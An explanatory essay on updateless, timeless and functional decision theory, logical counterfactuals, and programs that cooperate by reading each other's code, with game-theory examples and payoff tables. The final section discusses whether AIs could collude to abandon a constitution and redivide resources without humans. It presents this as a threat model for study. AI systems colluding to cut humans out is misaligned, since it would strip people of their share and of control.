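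One commenter replied that a UDT agent learns where it is within a fixed collection of possible worlds when it observes a coin, but learns what the collection contains when it calculates a digit of pi, which changes the value of its entire strategy. The commenter didn't know how to weigh the agent's view before the calculation against its view afterwards, but leaned towards not paying. Another commenter pointed out that an agent that had always found the digit obvious would never have agreed to the bet. Whether a capable agent should pay thus depends on how ignorant it, or its creator, once was. This is uncomfortable, but the argument for paying after an ordinary coin toss also depends on an earlier state of ignorance, so anyone who accepts that argument needs a reason to treat ignorance about pi differently.

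Slepnev took the problem to a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in September 2013. According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, the aim was an agent that pays in the mugging but calculates the digit when offered an ordinary bet. The group first tried to build a probability distribution over mathematical theories by adding axioms one at a time and rejecting only those that led to a short proof of a contradiction. This process could get stuck, because a statement and its negation might each lead to a short proof of a contradiction.

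The version that seemed to work uses random proofs. The agent samples valid proofs, with a probability that depends on their length, from several theories, some of which may be false, such as ordinary arithmetic plus "the billionth digit of pi is even". To evaluate an action, it counts how often each utility appears in proofs that start from "the agent takes this action" and end with a statement about the resulting utility. The agent also chooses which program to run next instead of directly choosing an answer. For an ordinary bet on the digit, it can choose the program "calculate the digit, then bet accordingly", which does well whichever theory is true. But the method needs a suitable weighting of the theories, and the notes don't provide one.

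A later method, logical induction, assigns probabilities to unproved statements in a principled way. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, a logical inductor gives every arithmetical sentence a probability each day, while a slow process of deduction reveals more theorems. This addresses the first job of Dai's mathematical intuition. But the probabilities change as theorems arrive, and an updateless agent would still need to know which day's probabilities to keep using.

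An agent could compromise by updating on its own calculations but not on its observations. It would pay after an ordinary coin toss but refuse once it knew the digit of pi, and it would never have to disregard its own reasoning. It would lose some value in Nesov's problem, which may be acceptable if such problems are rare. However, calculations can also leave an agent worse off in a problem much closer to Newcomb's original.

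### An agent that can simulate its predictor

Drescher proposed this case in 2010, and LessWrong readers know it as "agent simulates predictor" from *Example decision theory problem*. The agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to simulate the predictor completely. The predictor can't simulate the agent, so it relies on a general understanding of the agent's decision theory and abilities.

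The agent runs its simulation and learns the predictor's prediction. It then gives that prediction a probability of 1 whichever choice it considers, so taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can work out that a UDT agent with this much computing power will reason this way, so it correctly predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque one empty. The agent gets $1,000, while an agent too weak to run the simulation could have treated the prediction as depending on its choice and collected $1,000,000.

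To commit to one box before running the simulation, the agent needs a way to decide which calculations to postpone. If it uses everything it knows to decide this, it may already have used the information it was supposed to set aside, but if it uses very little, it may commit to something foolish.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes a related game that Slepnev devised. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing. The human can't predict the agent but has heard that it is a very good predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so better prediction has again left it with less.

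### Two attempts to formalise UDT

Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, researchers at MIRI, argued that a good decision theory needs two ideas from UDT, choosing whole policies and using logical counterfactuals. In one example, a researcher can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and an AI at least $150 million unless the AI pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release it only after confidently predicting that the AI will pay. If a version of CDT chooses its policy in advance and that choice can causally affect the prediction, it will refuse to pay and so avoid the blackmail. But the researcher may base the prediction on a copy of the AI's original code, obtained earlier. The CDT agent then treats the prediction as outside its control and pays. To refuse, it must recognise that the copy's decision and its own are outputs of the same algorithm.

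One way to formalise this is with a graph like TDT's, but nobody knew how to construct one in general. An agent would have to recognise its own algorithm even in another programming language, and it would have to represent partial connections, such as its link to an opponent who copies its move 80% of the time.

The other approach uses proofs instead of a graph. The agent lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it searches for a proof from the standard axioms of arithmetic that adopting one of the available policies leads to that outcome, checking the policies one by one. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. In the blackmail case, the best outcome is losing nothing. There is a proof that refusing leads to this outcome but none that paying does, so the agent refuses.

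This method can fail badly at evaluating other programs. For example, a program might always output "low" even though "high" would earn more. The axioms prove that it doesn't output "medium", and in ordinary logic a false statement implies everything, so they also prove that outputting "medium" would lead to the best outcome. The method avoids this mistake about itself, because a proof that it would not choose some policy would make it choose that policy. But it still requires an unlimited ability to tell whether a proof exists, and it can't handle environments with random outcomes.

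### The formula for functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, returned to graphs. Under functional decision theory (FDT), you choose as if setting the output of your decision function, the mathematical rule that takes your beliefs and observations and returns an action. With the notation slightly simplified, the formula is:

**choose the a that maximises E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))**

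Here a is an action, V is the agent's utility, and E denotes expected value. P is the agent's probability distribution, G is a graph of causal and logical dependencies, and x is what the agent has observed. "FDT(P, G, x)" inside the formula is the node in the agent's model that represents the output of its own decision function. As in TDT, the agent performs surgery on this node and works out what changes downstream.

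FDT takes its treatment of observations from UDT. A CDT agent that observes x conditions its probabilities on x. An FDT agent uses x only to identify which node to set, and leaves its probabilities unchanged. For example, take a version of Drescher's transparent-box problem in which a 99% accurate predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 in the small box on seeing the large one full. When CDT and EDT agents see the large box full, they compare $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and take both boxes. An FDT agent still counts the possibility that it would have seen an empty box. If it always takes both boxes when the large one is empty, then leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box is worth $990,010 in expectation, and taking it is worth $11,000. The FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000.

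Yudkowsky and Soares don't discuss counterfactual mugging, but their formula gives an answer. It doesn't condition on the coin having landed heads, so an FDT agent still counts the possible prize on tails, as a UDT agent does, and pays. (One expression in their discussion of the transparent boxes does include the observation "full", and conditioning on heads in the same way would make the agent refuse. But their calculation for the boxes ignores it.)

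The printed FDT formula ranges over actions, not policies. In two footnotes, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses a policy, and that the difference matters only in certain multi-agent problems. It could matter in Dai's game with two numbered copies, where the best output for one copy depends on the other's, but it doesn't matter in counterfactual mugging, where only the output on "heads" matters. As printed, FDT is therefore updateless but closer to UDT 1.0 than to UDT 1.1.

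The formula doesn't determine what the agent should do about the digit of pi. If the agent has already worked out that the digit is even and included this in P, it will refuse to pay. If P still gives the digit a 50% chance of being odd, and the agent receives the proof as part of x, it will pay. FDT needs a rule for which calculations belong in P, which is the same question Slepnev raised.

FDT also needs someone to supply G, the graph of dependencies. Yudkowsky and Soares call working out logical dependencies from evidence perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. They regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical, since matheticians reason comfortably about what would follow from conjectures that may be false. But an FDT agent may have to consider an output it is almost certain it won't give, whereas a mathematician usually doesn't know that the conjecture is false.

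### Does getting richer show that a choice was rational?

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. He later published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He thought logical counterfactuals were a serious gap. If anything that follows mathematically from a false supposition counts as what would have happened, then supposing that FDT recommends two boxes implies that the opaque box is empty and also contains a million dollars. He asked why the agent couldn't instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes two boxes", which isn't a mathematical falsehood.

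Schwarz's main disagreement was about how to measure success. Suppose you can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and you know you will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent may refuse because agents who refuse are less likely to receive such threats, but Schwarz considers this irrelevant to someone who has already received one. Among people facing the same threat, those who pay do better. FDT agents may do better over their lifetimes because they face fewer threats, but he thinks this is a different comparison and doesn't show that refusing is rational.

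Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a decision theory should be judged by how much utility its followers can expect, including the effects of being predictable. In their example, a blackmailer threatens to publish information that will cost you $1,000,000 unless you pay $1,000. If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for someone who would pay 0.09% of the time, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even after receiving the threat. It would pay if the error rate were above 0.1%.

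Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim to "fair" problems, where the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. Schwarz answers that a defender of CDT won't accept Newcomb's problem as fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no formal definition of fairness. One difficulty is that a game could punish everyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. The payoff would depend only on the act, but FDT agents would always lose.

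Schwarz's own counterexample concerns a man deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. So FDT recommends that he have children, and he has a worse life than a CDT agent in his position. The outcome depends on the father's choice as well as the son's, which a defender could call unfair. But the same is true of a Prisoner's Dilemma against your twin, where FDT's supporters count cooperation as a success. They would do better to accept the result and argue that a family of CDT agents would have died out. Schwarz could agree that the family would have died out and still deny that this gives the son a reason to have children.

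The argument is therefore about which comparison matters, and more examples of agents getting rich won't resolve it. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) proposes judging a theory by how well people would do if an intervention such as education made a whole population follow it. Under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure tells each agent to maximise a subjective model of its own counterfactual utility. This makes the standard clearer, but Schwarz has already said that average success across a population is the wrong test. He prefers to ask how well a theory does across many decision problems, however the agent came to face them.

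### Conditioning and Dai's second thoughts

Dai prefers conditioning to surgery on a graph. An agent that conditions on an output supposes that it will choose that output and draws whatever conclusions follow. In an exchange with Yudkowsky about two options, A6 and A7, Dai said that an agent considering A6 should assume that A6 has the higher expected utility. A very similar agent about to make the same decision would then also choose A6. Yudkowsky wanted to block the inference that A6 must have been better.

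One of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples illustrates the usual complaint about conditioning, that it makes agents pay for good news, but it isn't an argument against Dai's approach. In the example, an honest predictor sends you a letter asking for $1,000. It sends the letter only if your house has no termites and you will pay, or has termites and you won't. Once the letter arrives, paying proves that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. FDT and CDT agents refuse. The EDT agent makes this mistake because it conditions on receiving the letter before it chooses. An agent that conditions on its policy without first updating on the letter, as Dai proposes, also refuses, as long as its policy is no evidence about termites. A more serious difficulty is that ordinary probability theory doesn't define probabilities conditional on an event with zero probability, so an agent certain of its own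 output can't condition on a different one.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) avoids this by leaving the agent uncertain about which policy it is running. The agent treats both itself and its universe as unknown programs, so supposing that it takes an action changes what it expects from similar agents. The paper describes logical counterfactuals as FDT's "most problematic element" and gets some of the same behaviour from Bayesian inference. This is an advantage over a theory that needs a graph nobody can construct, but it doesn't resolve how an agent should handle facts it has already calculated.

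By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, he suggested that MIRI might have attracted more interest from philosophers by presenting this line of work as a source of new problems instead of a clear advance. He added that this was probably unfair, since he hadn't objected when MIRI sent him drafts. In the early days UDT had seemed to solve several problems at once, and nobody knew that the remaining ones would stay open so long.

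Two items on his list continue the problems in this section. It was unclear how to make an agent updateless about logic. It was also unclear how to define logical conditionals or counterfactuals, and whether using either would lead to reasonable decisions. In other items, he questions whether UDT applies to people at all. A UDT agent has preferences about how the world's programs run, with no special place for "me", whereas people seem to care about themselves in particular. A UDT agent also has access to its own source code. Without such access, people have no clear way to work out how their decisions correlate with anyone else's.

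One reader replied that he and a colleague had spent months formalising logical updatelessness with logical inductors, and had run into some of the same problems. Another was more optimistic because of infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning in which an agent considers sets of possible environments and judges a policy by how it does in the worst one. This reader thought progress there supported the intuition behind UDT, though not any of its old formalisations. Dai remained sceptical because, in his experience, approaches that look close to solving a philosophical problem tend to reveal new problems.

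*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) turns part of this theory into a working procedure. At each step, the agent calculates the worst-case expected reward of every policy on a finite list, acts on the best one and updates its beliefs. In problems like Newcomb's, the environments it considers can depend directly on the policy, so the agent can account for a predictor that responds to what the agent would do. But the agent's model has to include that dependence, just as FDT needs a graph that connects a decision to the prediction of it.

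## Agents whose choices depend on each other

In the other two problems on Yudkowsky's July list, each agent is deciding how to respond to other agents that are doing the same, whereas Omega responds to your choice in a fixed way.

### How symmetry ends the regress

In *Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve*, Yudkowsky's rule for the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate only with a player who will cooperate if they predict that you will, and defect otherwise. If they would cooperate whatever you did, you would gain by defecting. But the other player follows the same rule, so each must know how the other will decide before deciding, and the reasoning has no starting point.

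Both players can skip this reasoning if their situations are symmetric. Suppose each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 6 and the other player gets 0. Two players who run the same algorithm on the same information will make the same choice, so they compare 5 with 1 and cooperate. One reader objected that identical strategies can produce different acts if they involve chance. They can, but if each player independently cooperates with probability p, each can expect 1 + 4p, so both do best by always cooperating.

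In an asymmetric game, "the same choice" may have no clear meaning. If a seller would take anything above $100 for a painting and a buyer would pay up to $200, both want a deal, but knowing that they reason alike doesn't determine the price. They could split the difference at $150, but $50 may matter far more to one of them than to the other.

### Dai's tournament and the order of moves

Dai was the reader who proposed the tournament with these payoffs, in which you do better by entering a CDT program than a TDT program. Yudkowsky placed the case outside TDT's scope, but he also asked what would happen if the TDT programs defected whenever they saw a CDT entry. The CDT entry would then earn 1, and you would do better to submit a TDT program. But defecting would leave the TDT programs with 1 each instead of an expected 2.5, so you might submit the CDT program anyway and expect them to give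 in.

In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Dai pointed out that the game has at least two equilibria, meaning combinations of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own. In one, you submit a CDT program and the others tolerate it. In another, you don't submit one because they would punish it. The outcome depends on whose strategy the other side treats as given. Chronological order doesn't determine this, because the agents respond to predictions of each other's strategies. Yudkowsky called the question of who acts first in such negotiations another open problem.

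Dai suggested that the order of moves depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, then B logically moves first, because B can treat A's choice as a response to its own, while A has to take B's choice as given. Moving second is a disadvantage in Chicken, where two drivers speed towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who can predict the opponent perfectly will swerve for anyone who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Extra computing power similarly leaves an agent worse off when it simulates its predictor. But Dai accepted that moving second is much better in rock-paper-scissors.

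Yudkowsky didn't think computing power should ever harm a rational agent. If both players want to move first, he argued, probably neither will, and the solution won't involve a fixed order. He compared submitting a CDT program to entering a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it. With Dai's payoffs, TDT agents do better by cooperating as long as fewer than 80% of their opponents are cardboard. The cardboard gets a higher payoff than they do, but Yudkowsky denied that this makes it more rational. He also questioned whether it moves first, since you submitted it only because you had predicted how TDT agents would respond.

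That last point doesn't apply if nobody chose the cardboard. Another commenter imagined a population of TDT agents in which a random mutation produces Bob, who follows CDT and plays Prisoner's Dilemmas against neighbours who can't tell which theory he follows. Bob defects and prospers. If success leads to more offspring, his descendants' share of the population will grow until it reaches 80%. Beyond that, the TDT agents defect too and everyone gets a payoff of 1. Yudkowsky conceded in this exchange that his theory's incomplete account of logical order was "the real key issue".

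Yudkowsky (2016) returned to the example seven years later in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*. He considers a tournament between one CDT agent and 99 agents that follow a logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes TDT, UDT and FDT. Every agent plays every other once. Two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. The CDT agent collects 297 and each LDT agent 196. A commenter denied that the LDT agents lose in any important sense, since they would get only 99 each if they all defected.

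Yudkowsky argued that CDT deserves no credit for the 297, because an LDT agent with a slightly different algorithm, which didn't see its choice as linked to the others', would defect and do just as well. This works only while such variants are rare, because if every agent considered itself a special case, they would all defect. He also argued that the contest is unfair, because each LDT agent faces 98 opponents who mirror its choices and the CDT agent faces none. He granted that the tournament seems fairly realistic, and that such cases technically refute the claim that LDT succeeds on every problem CDT considers fair and on others too.

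### Programs that read each other's code

The regress is easier to study if the players are computer programs that receive each other's source code before they move. A program that simulates its opponent will run forever against a copy of itself, since each simulation contains another. Slepnev avoided this in *Reformalizing PD*, a LessWrong post from 2009, by having the program read its opponent's code without running it. The program begins with a fixed block of code and cooperates if its opponent begins with the same block. Otherwise, it does whatever its author wants, such as defecting.

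Slepnev's later post *Loebian cooperation version 2* gave a shorter version, a program that cooperates if and only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. If both players submit this program, both get 5. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and the first player gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. J. V. Howard had already published such a program in 1988, and in 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz had used the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither player would gain by replacing their own.

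The trick requires a guarantee that the code you read is the code that will run, and that the hardware will interpret it as you do. It is also fragile, because two programs that differ only in a comment, or are written in different programming languages, will defect against each other even if their programmers had the same intention.

In July 2010 Slepnev proposed a more flexible method in *AI cooperation in practice*. Each program searches for a proof that its own output will equal the other's, cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. This was his formal version of Yudkowsky's rule, and it works even when the two programs are written differently. Against a program that always defects, it finds no proof and defects. The two outputs then match, but the program could not have proved this in advance, because the proof would require its proof system to prove its own consistency. Gödel's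 second incompleteness theorem shows that no consistent system of this kind can do that.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) developed this approach into a general theory. Its simplest program, FairBot, cooperates if and only if it can prove from the standard axioms of arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. If the axioms are sound, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

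When two FairBots meet, each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, implies that both will find such a proof and cooperate, rather than both failing and defecting. Under the theorem, if you can prove from the axioms that a statement P is true if it is provable, then you can prove P itself.

The usual proof constructs a sentence L equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". If L is provable, then so are "if L is provable, then P" and "L is provable". These two sentences imply P, so P is also provable and, by assumption, true. This argument proves "if L is provable, then P", which is equivalent to L. So L is provable, and P follows.

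Now let A be the statement "the first FairBot cooperates" and B the statement "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument has four steps:

1. If A is provable, then B is true, because the second FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of A. Likewise, if B is provable, then A is true.
2. If "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable, so both are true.
3. Step 2 has the form that Löb's theorem requires, with "A and B" as P. So "A and B" is provable.
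4. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates.

The programs cooperate rather than defect because each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and defects only if its search fails. The argument doesn't require the two programs to be alike, so FairBots written in different languages can cooperate, even if their axioms differ somewhat.

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so passes up the payoff of 6 it would get by defecting. Yudkowsky's rule was meant to avoid this. Barasz and his co-authors defend taking the 6 with the example of someone deciding whether to go out with a cold. The virus "cooperates" by not mutating into something worse, but people don't feel obliged to spread it in return.

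They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot uses the axioms of arithmetic plus the assumption that they are consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot will cooperate. Showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that the axioms are consistent, since anything can be proved from inconsistent axioms. The table gives the payoff to the program in each row, using Dai's numbers. CliqueBot is Barasz and his co-authors' name for the program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

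| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| PrudentBot | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

PrudentBot needs the test against DefectBot. A program of this type that checks only what its opponent does against it can't cooperate with FairBot and also defect against CooperateBot, because in both cases the check would show only that the opponent provably cooperates. PrudentBot still isn't the best possible program. Someone could write a "TrollBot" that cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, and PrudentBot would do badly against it. For any program, there is an opponent that defects against it just because it is that program.

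These proofs concern programs with unlimited time to search. Barasz and colleagues note that a FairBot that checks only proofs up to some length will still cooperate with its copy if the limit is high enough. The mathematician Andrew Critch later proved a version of Löb's theorem for provers with limited resources, which extends the result to bounded programs. Finding the proofs by brute force is still very slow. Slepnev estimated that his programs would need a proof about 10,000 symbols long, while a commenter on his 2010 post estimated that a computer the size of the universe could search proofs up to about 500 symbols long.

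Simulation can take much less computation if it includes chance. Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher in game theory, proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When it plays against a copy of itself, the chain of simulations ends after 1/ε levels on average. The last level always cooperates, and every level above copies that result. If you enter a program that always defects against it, you get 1 + 5ε on average, far less than the 5 you would get by cooperating.

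This method doesn't extend easily to three or more players. In the AXRP podcast interview *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Oesterheld discusses a follow-up paper he wrote with Emery Cooper and Vincent Conitzer about which outcomes simulation can support. Their programs work in larger games and support many more outcomes, especially if all the players can see the same random numbers.

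### Too many possible bargains

Having more possible outcomes doesn't help the players choose one. Even in the symmetrical Prisoner's Dilemma, your program could defect with probability q if the other program always cooperates, and defect with certainty otherwise. If the other program cooperates, your expected payoff is 5 + q and the other player's is 5 − 5q. If q is 0.7, you get 5.7 and the other player gets 1.5, which is still better for them than the 1 they would get by refusing. If the other program accepts exactly this deal and otherwise defects, each program is a best response to the other. The same is true for any q below 0.8, and for the mirror-image deals that favour the other player.

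A commenter on *Reformalizing PD* saw that allowing chance turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into something like an ultimatum game, in which one side proposes a division and the other can only accept or refuse. Slepnev suggested having the shared block of code play the best symmetrical strategy, which is mutual cooperation in this case. In asymmetric games, he thought the difficulty was fair division, not self-reference. If everyone accepted some procedure as fair, his trick would enforce the result. Proof-based programs have the same limitation. Barasz and his co-authors note that programs like FairBot turn any finite game between themselves into a coordination or bargaining game, and they list how to resolve that game as an open problem.

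Slepnev came to think that no unique solution would emerge. In the discussion of *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium*, he recalled predicting that proof-based agents would lead to "a zoo of solutions", and he thought they had. He wanted to separate the problems that decision theory can handle, where all the players want the same thing, from those it can't. According to *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, a UDT agent chooses its policy before it looks at the world, so it has little information about which equilibrium the other agents expect.

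If an agent treats the other side's demand as fixed, it will accept any demand that leaves it slightly better off than refusing. Each agent therefore has a reason to fix its demand first, which LessWrong contributors call a commitment race. Suppose A decides whether to cheat B, and B then decides whether to punish A, even though punishing A also hurts B. If A predicts that B will punish, A won't cheat. But A could also resolve to cheat whatever it predicts, expecting B to foresee this and decide that punishing is pointless. An agent that commits before thinking gains an advantage over a slower one, but it may commit to something foolish. For instance, if both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma demand 5.7, they both end up with 1.

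In 2009, Yudkowsky suggested ignoring most threats, because giving in to them encourages more, and responding to offers that you want others to make. This is sensible, but to tell a threat from an offer you need to know what you are entitled to, and the parties often disagree about that. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* warns against treating all cooperation as a Prisoner's Dilemma. Conditional commitments work when everyone agrees on the outcome to aim for. Humans have evolved some shared taste for symmetrical ideas of fairness, but AI systems with very different values might prefer to risk conflict for a larger share.

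### Ten agents and a pie

Hanson's pie has the opposite difficulty, because no division is secure if groups of agents can make new agreements. Any six of the ten agents can impose a division by majority vote. In the table, agents 1 and 2 leave the first coalition and join agents 7 to 10. Agents 7 and 8 then leave the second coalition and join agents 3 to 6, who get nothing under the second division.

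| Agents | First division | Second division | Third division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1/6 each | 1/4 each | 0 |
| 3 to 6 | 1/6 each | 0 | 1/6 each |
| 7 and 8 | 0 | 1/8 each | 1/6 each |
| 9 and 10 | 0 | 1/8 each | 0 |

Every member of each new majority gains from the change. In the third division, as in the first, six agents each hold a sixth, so the process can start again.

No other division would stop it. Any six agents who together hold less than the whole pie can each gain by voting to take the rest and split it equally among themselves. A stable division would therefore have to give the whole pie to every possible group of six. But each agent belongs to 126 of the 210 possible groups, so a group holds six tenths of the pie on average. At least one group holds no more than that, and its members can each gain at least a fifteenth of the pie by voting together. Even the equal division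 fails, since any six agents can raise their shares from a tenth to a sixth.

In cooperative game theory, the core is the set of divisions that no coalition can improve on. A commenter on the July post noted that the core of this game is empty, that social choice theorists study the same problem as "majority cycling", and that nobody seemed to have a really good solution. The core is empty because of the voting rule, not because the agents reason badly. If a new division needed all ten votes, every division of the whole pie would be stable, since nobody could gain without someone else losing.

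Letting the agents read each other's code doesn't help either. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* defines a strong Nash equilibrium as one in which no coalition can make its members better off by changing strategies together while everyone else's stay the same. The pie game has none, even between programs, because six programs can impose a new division whatever the other four do. An ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching alone, is far too easy to reach, because if all ten agents vote for the same division, however unfair, a single dissenter can't change the result. Barasz and his co-authors list a three-agent version among their open problems, in which a majority must agree on how to split a prize or all three lose it.

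### What bargaining rules can add

Several readers of the July post thought that limits on bargaining would end the cycle. One predicted that the agents would settle on equal shares if they lost something by delaying. Another mentioned Rubinstein's bargaining model, in which players take turns making offers and prefer to receive their share sooner. Rules like these can produce a division, but the shares may be far from equal.

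Suppose a lottery picks one agent to propose a division and everyone votes immediately. If the proposal fails, a tenth of the pie spoils and the lottery picks again. Every agent has the same prospects before each draw, so each can expect a tenth of the remaining pie. Rejecting the first proposal is therefore worth 9% of the original pie to each agent. The proposer needs five other votes, so it offers five agents 9% each and keeps 55%. The other four get nothing. This calculation assumes that the agents ignore what happened in earlier rounds. If they can punish each other for past proposals, many other divisions become possible.

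Another reader proposed a pact in which six agents promise to split the pie equally, stay together, and replace any deserter with an outsider, who receives slightly more than a sixth. One deserter and the four agents outside the pact would have only five of the six votes they need. But two deserters could form a majority with those four, so the pact is secure only if its members can bind themselves. Even then, 210 such pacts are possible, and every agent wants to belong to whichever one forms first, which leads back to a commitment race.

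Hanson argued from the pie example that if a constitution governed a society of humans and AIs, the AIs could not conspire to change it and cut the humans out, because any new compact would lose to another. Yudkowsky did not intend to rely on this. He wanted a formal theory of how ideal agents behave in such cases, and expected it to prove that they would shed the constitution "like used snakeskin".

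His doubt seems justified. When the core is empty, every arrangement is vulnerable, including the existing one, unless something else deters changes to it. If the AIs can form winning coalitions without human votes, they can keep redividing the pie without ever giving the humans a share.
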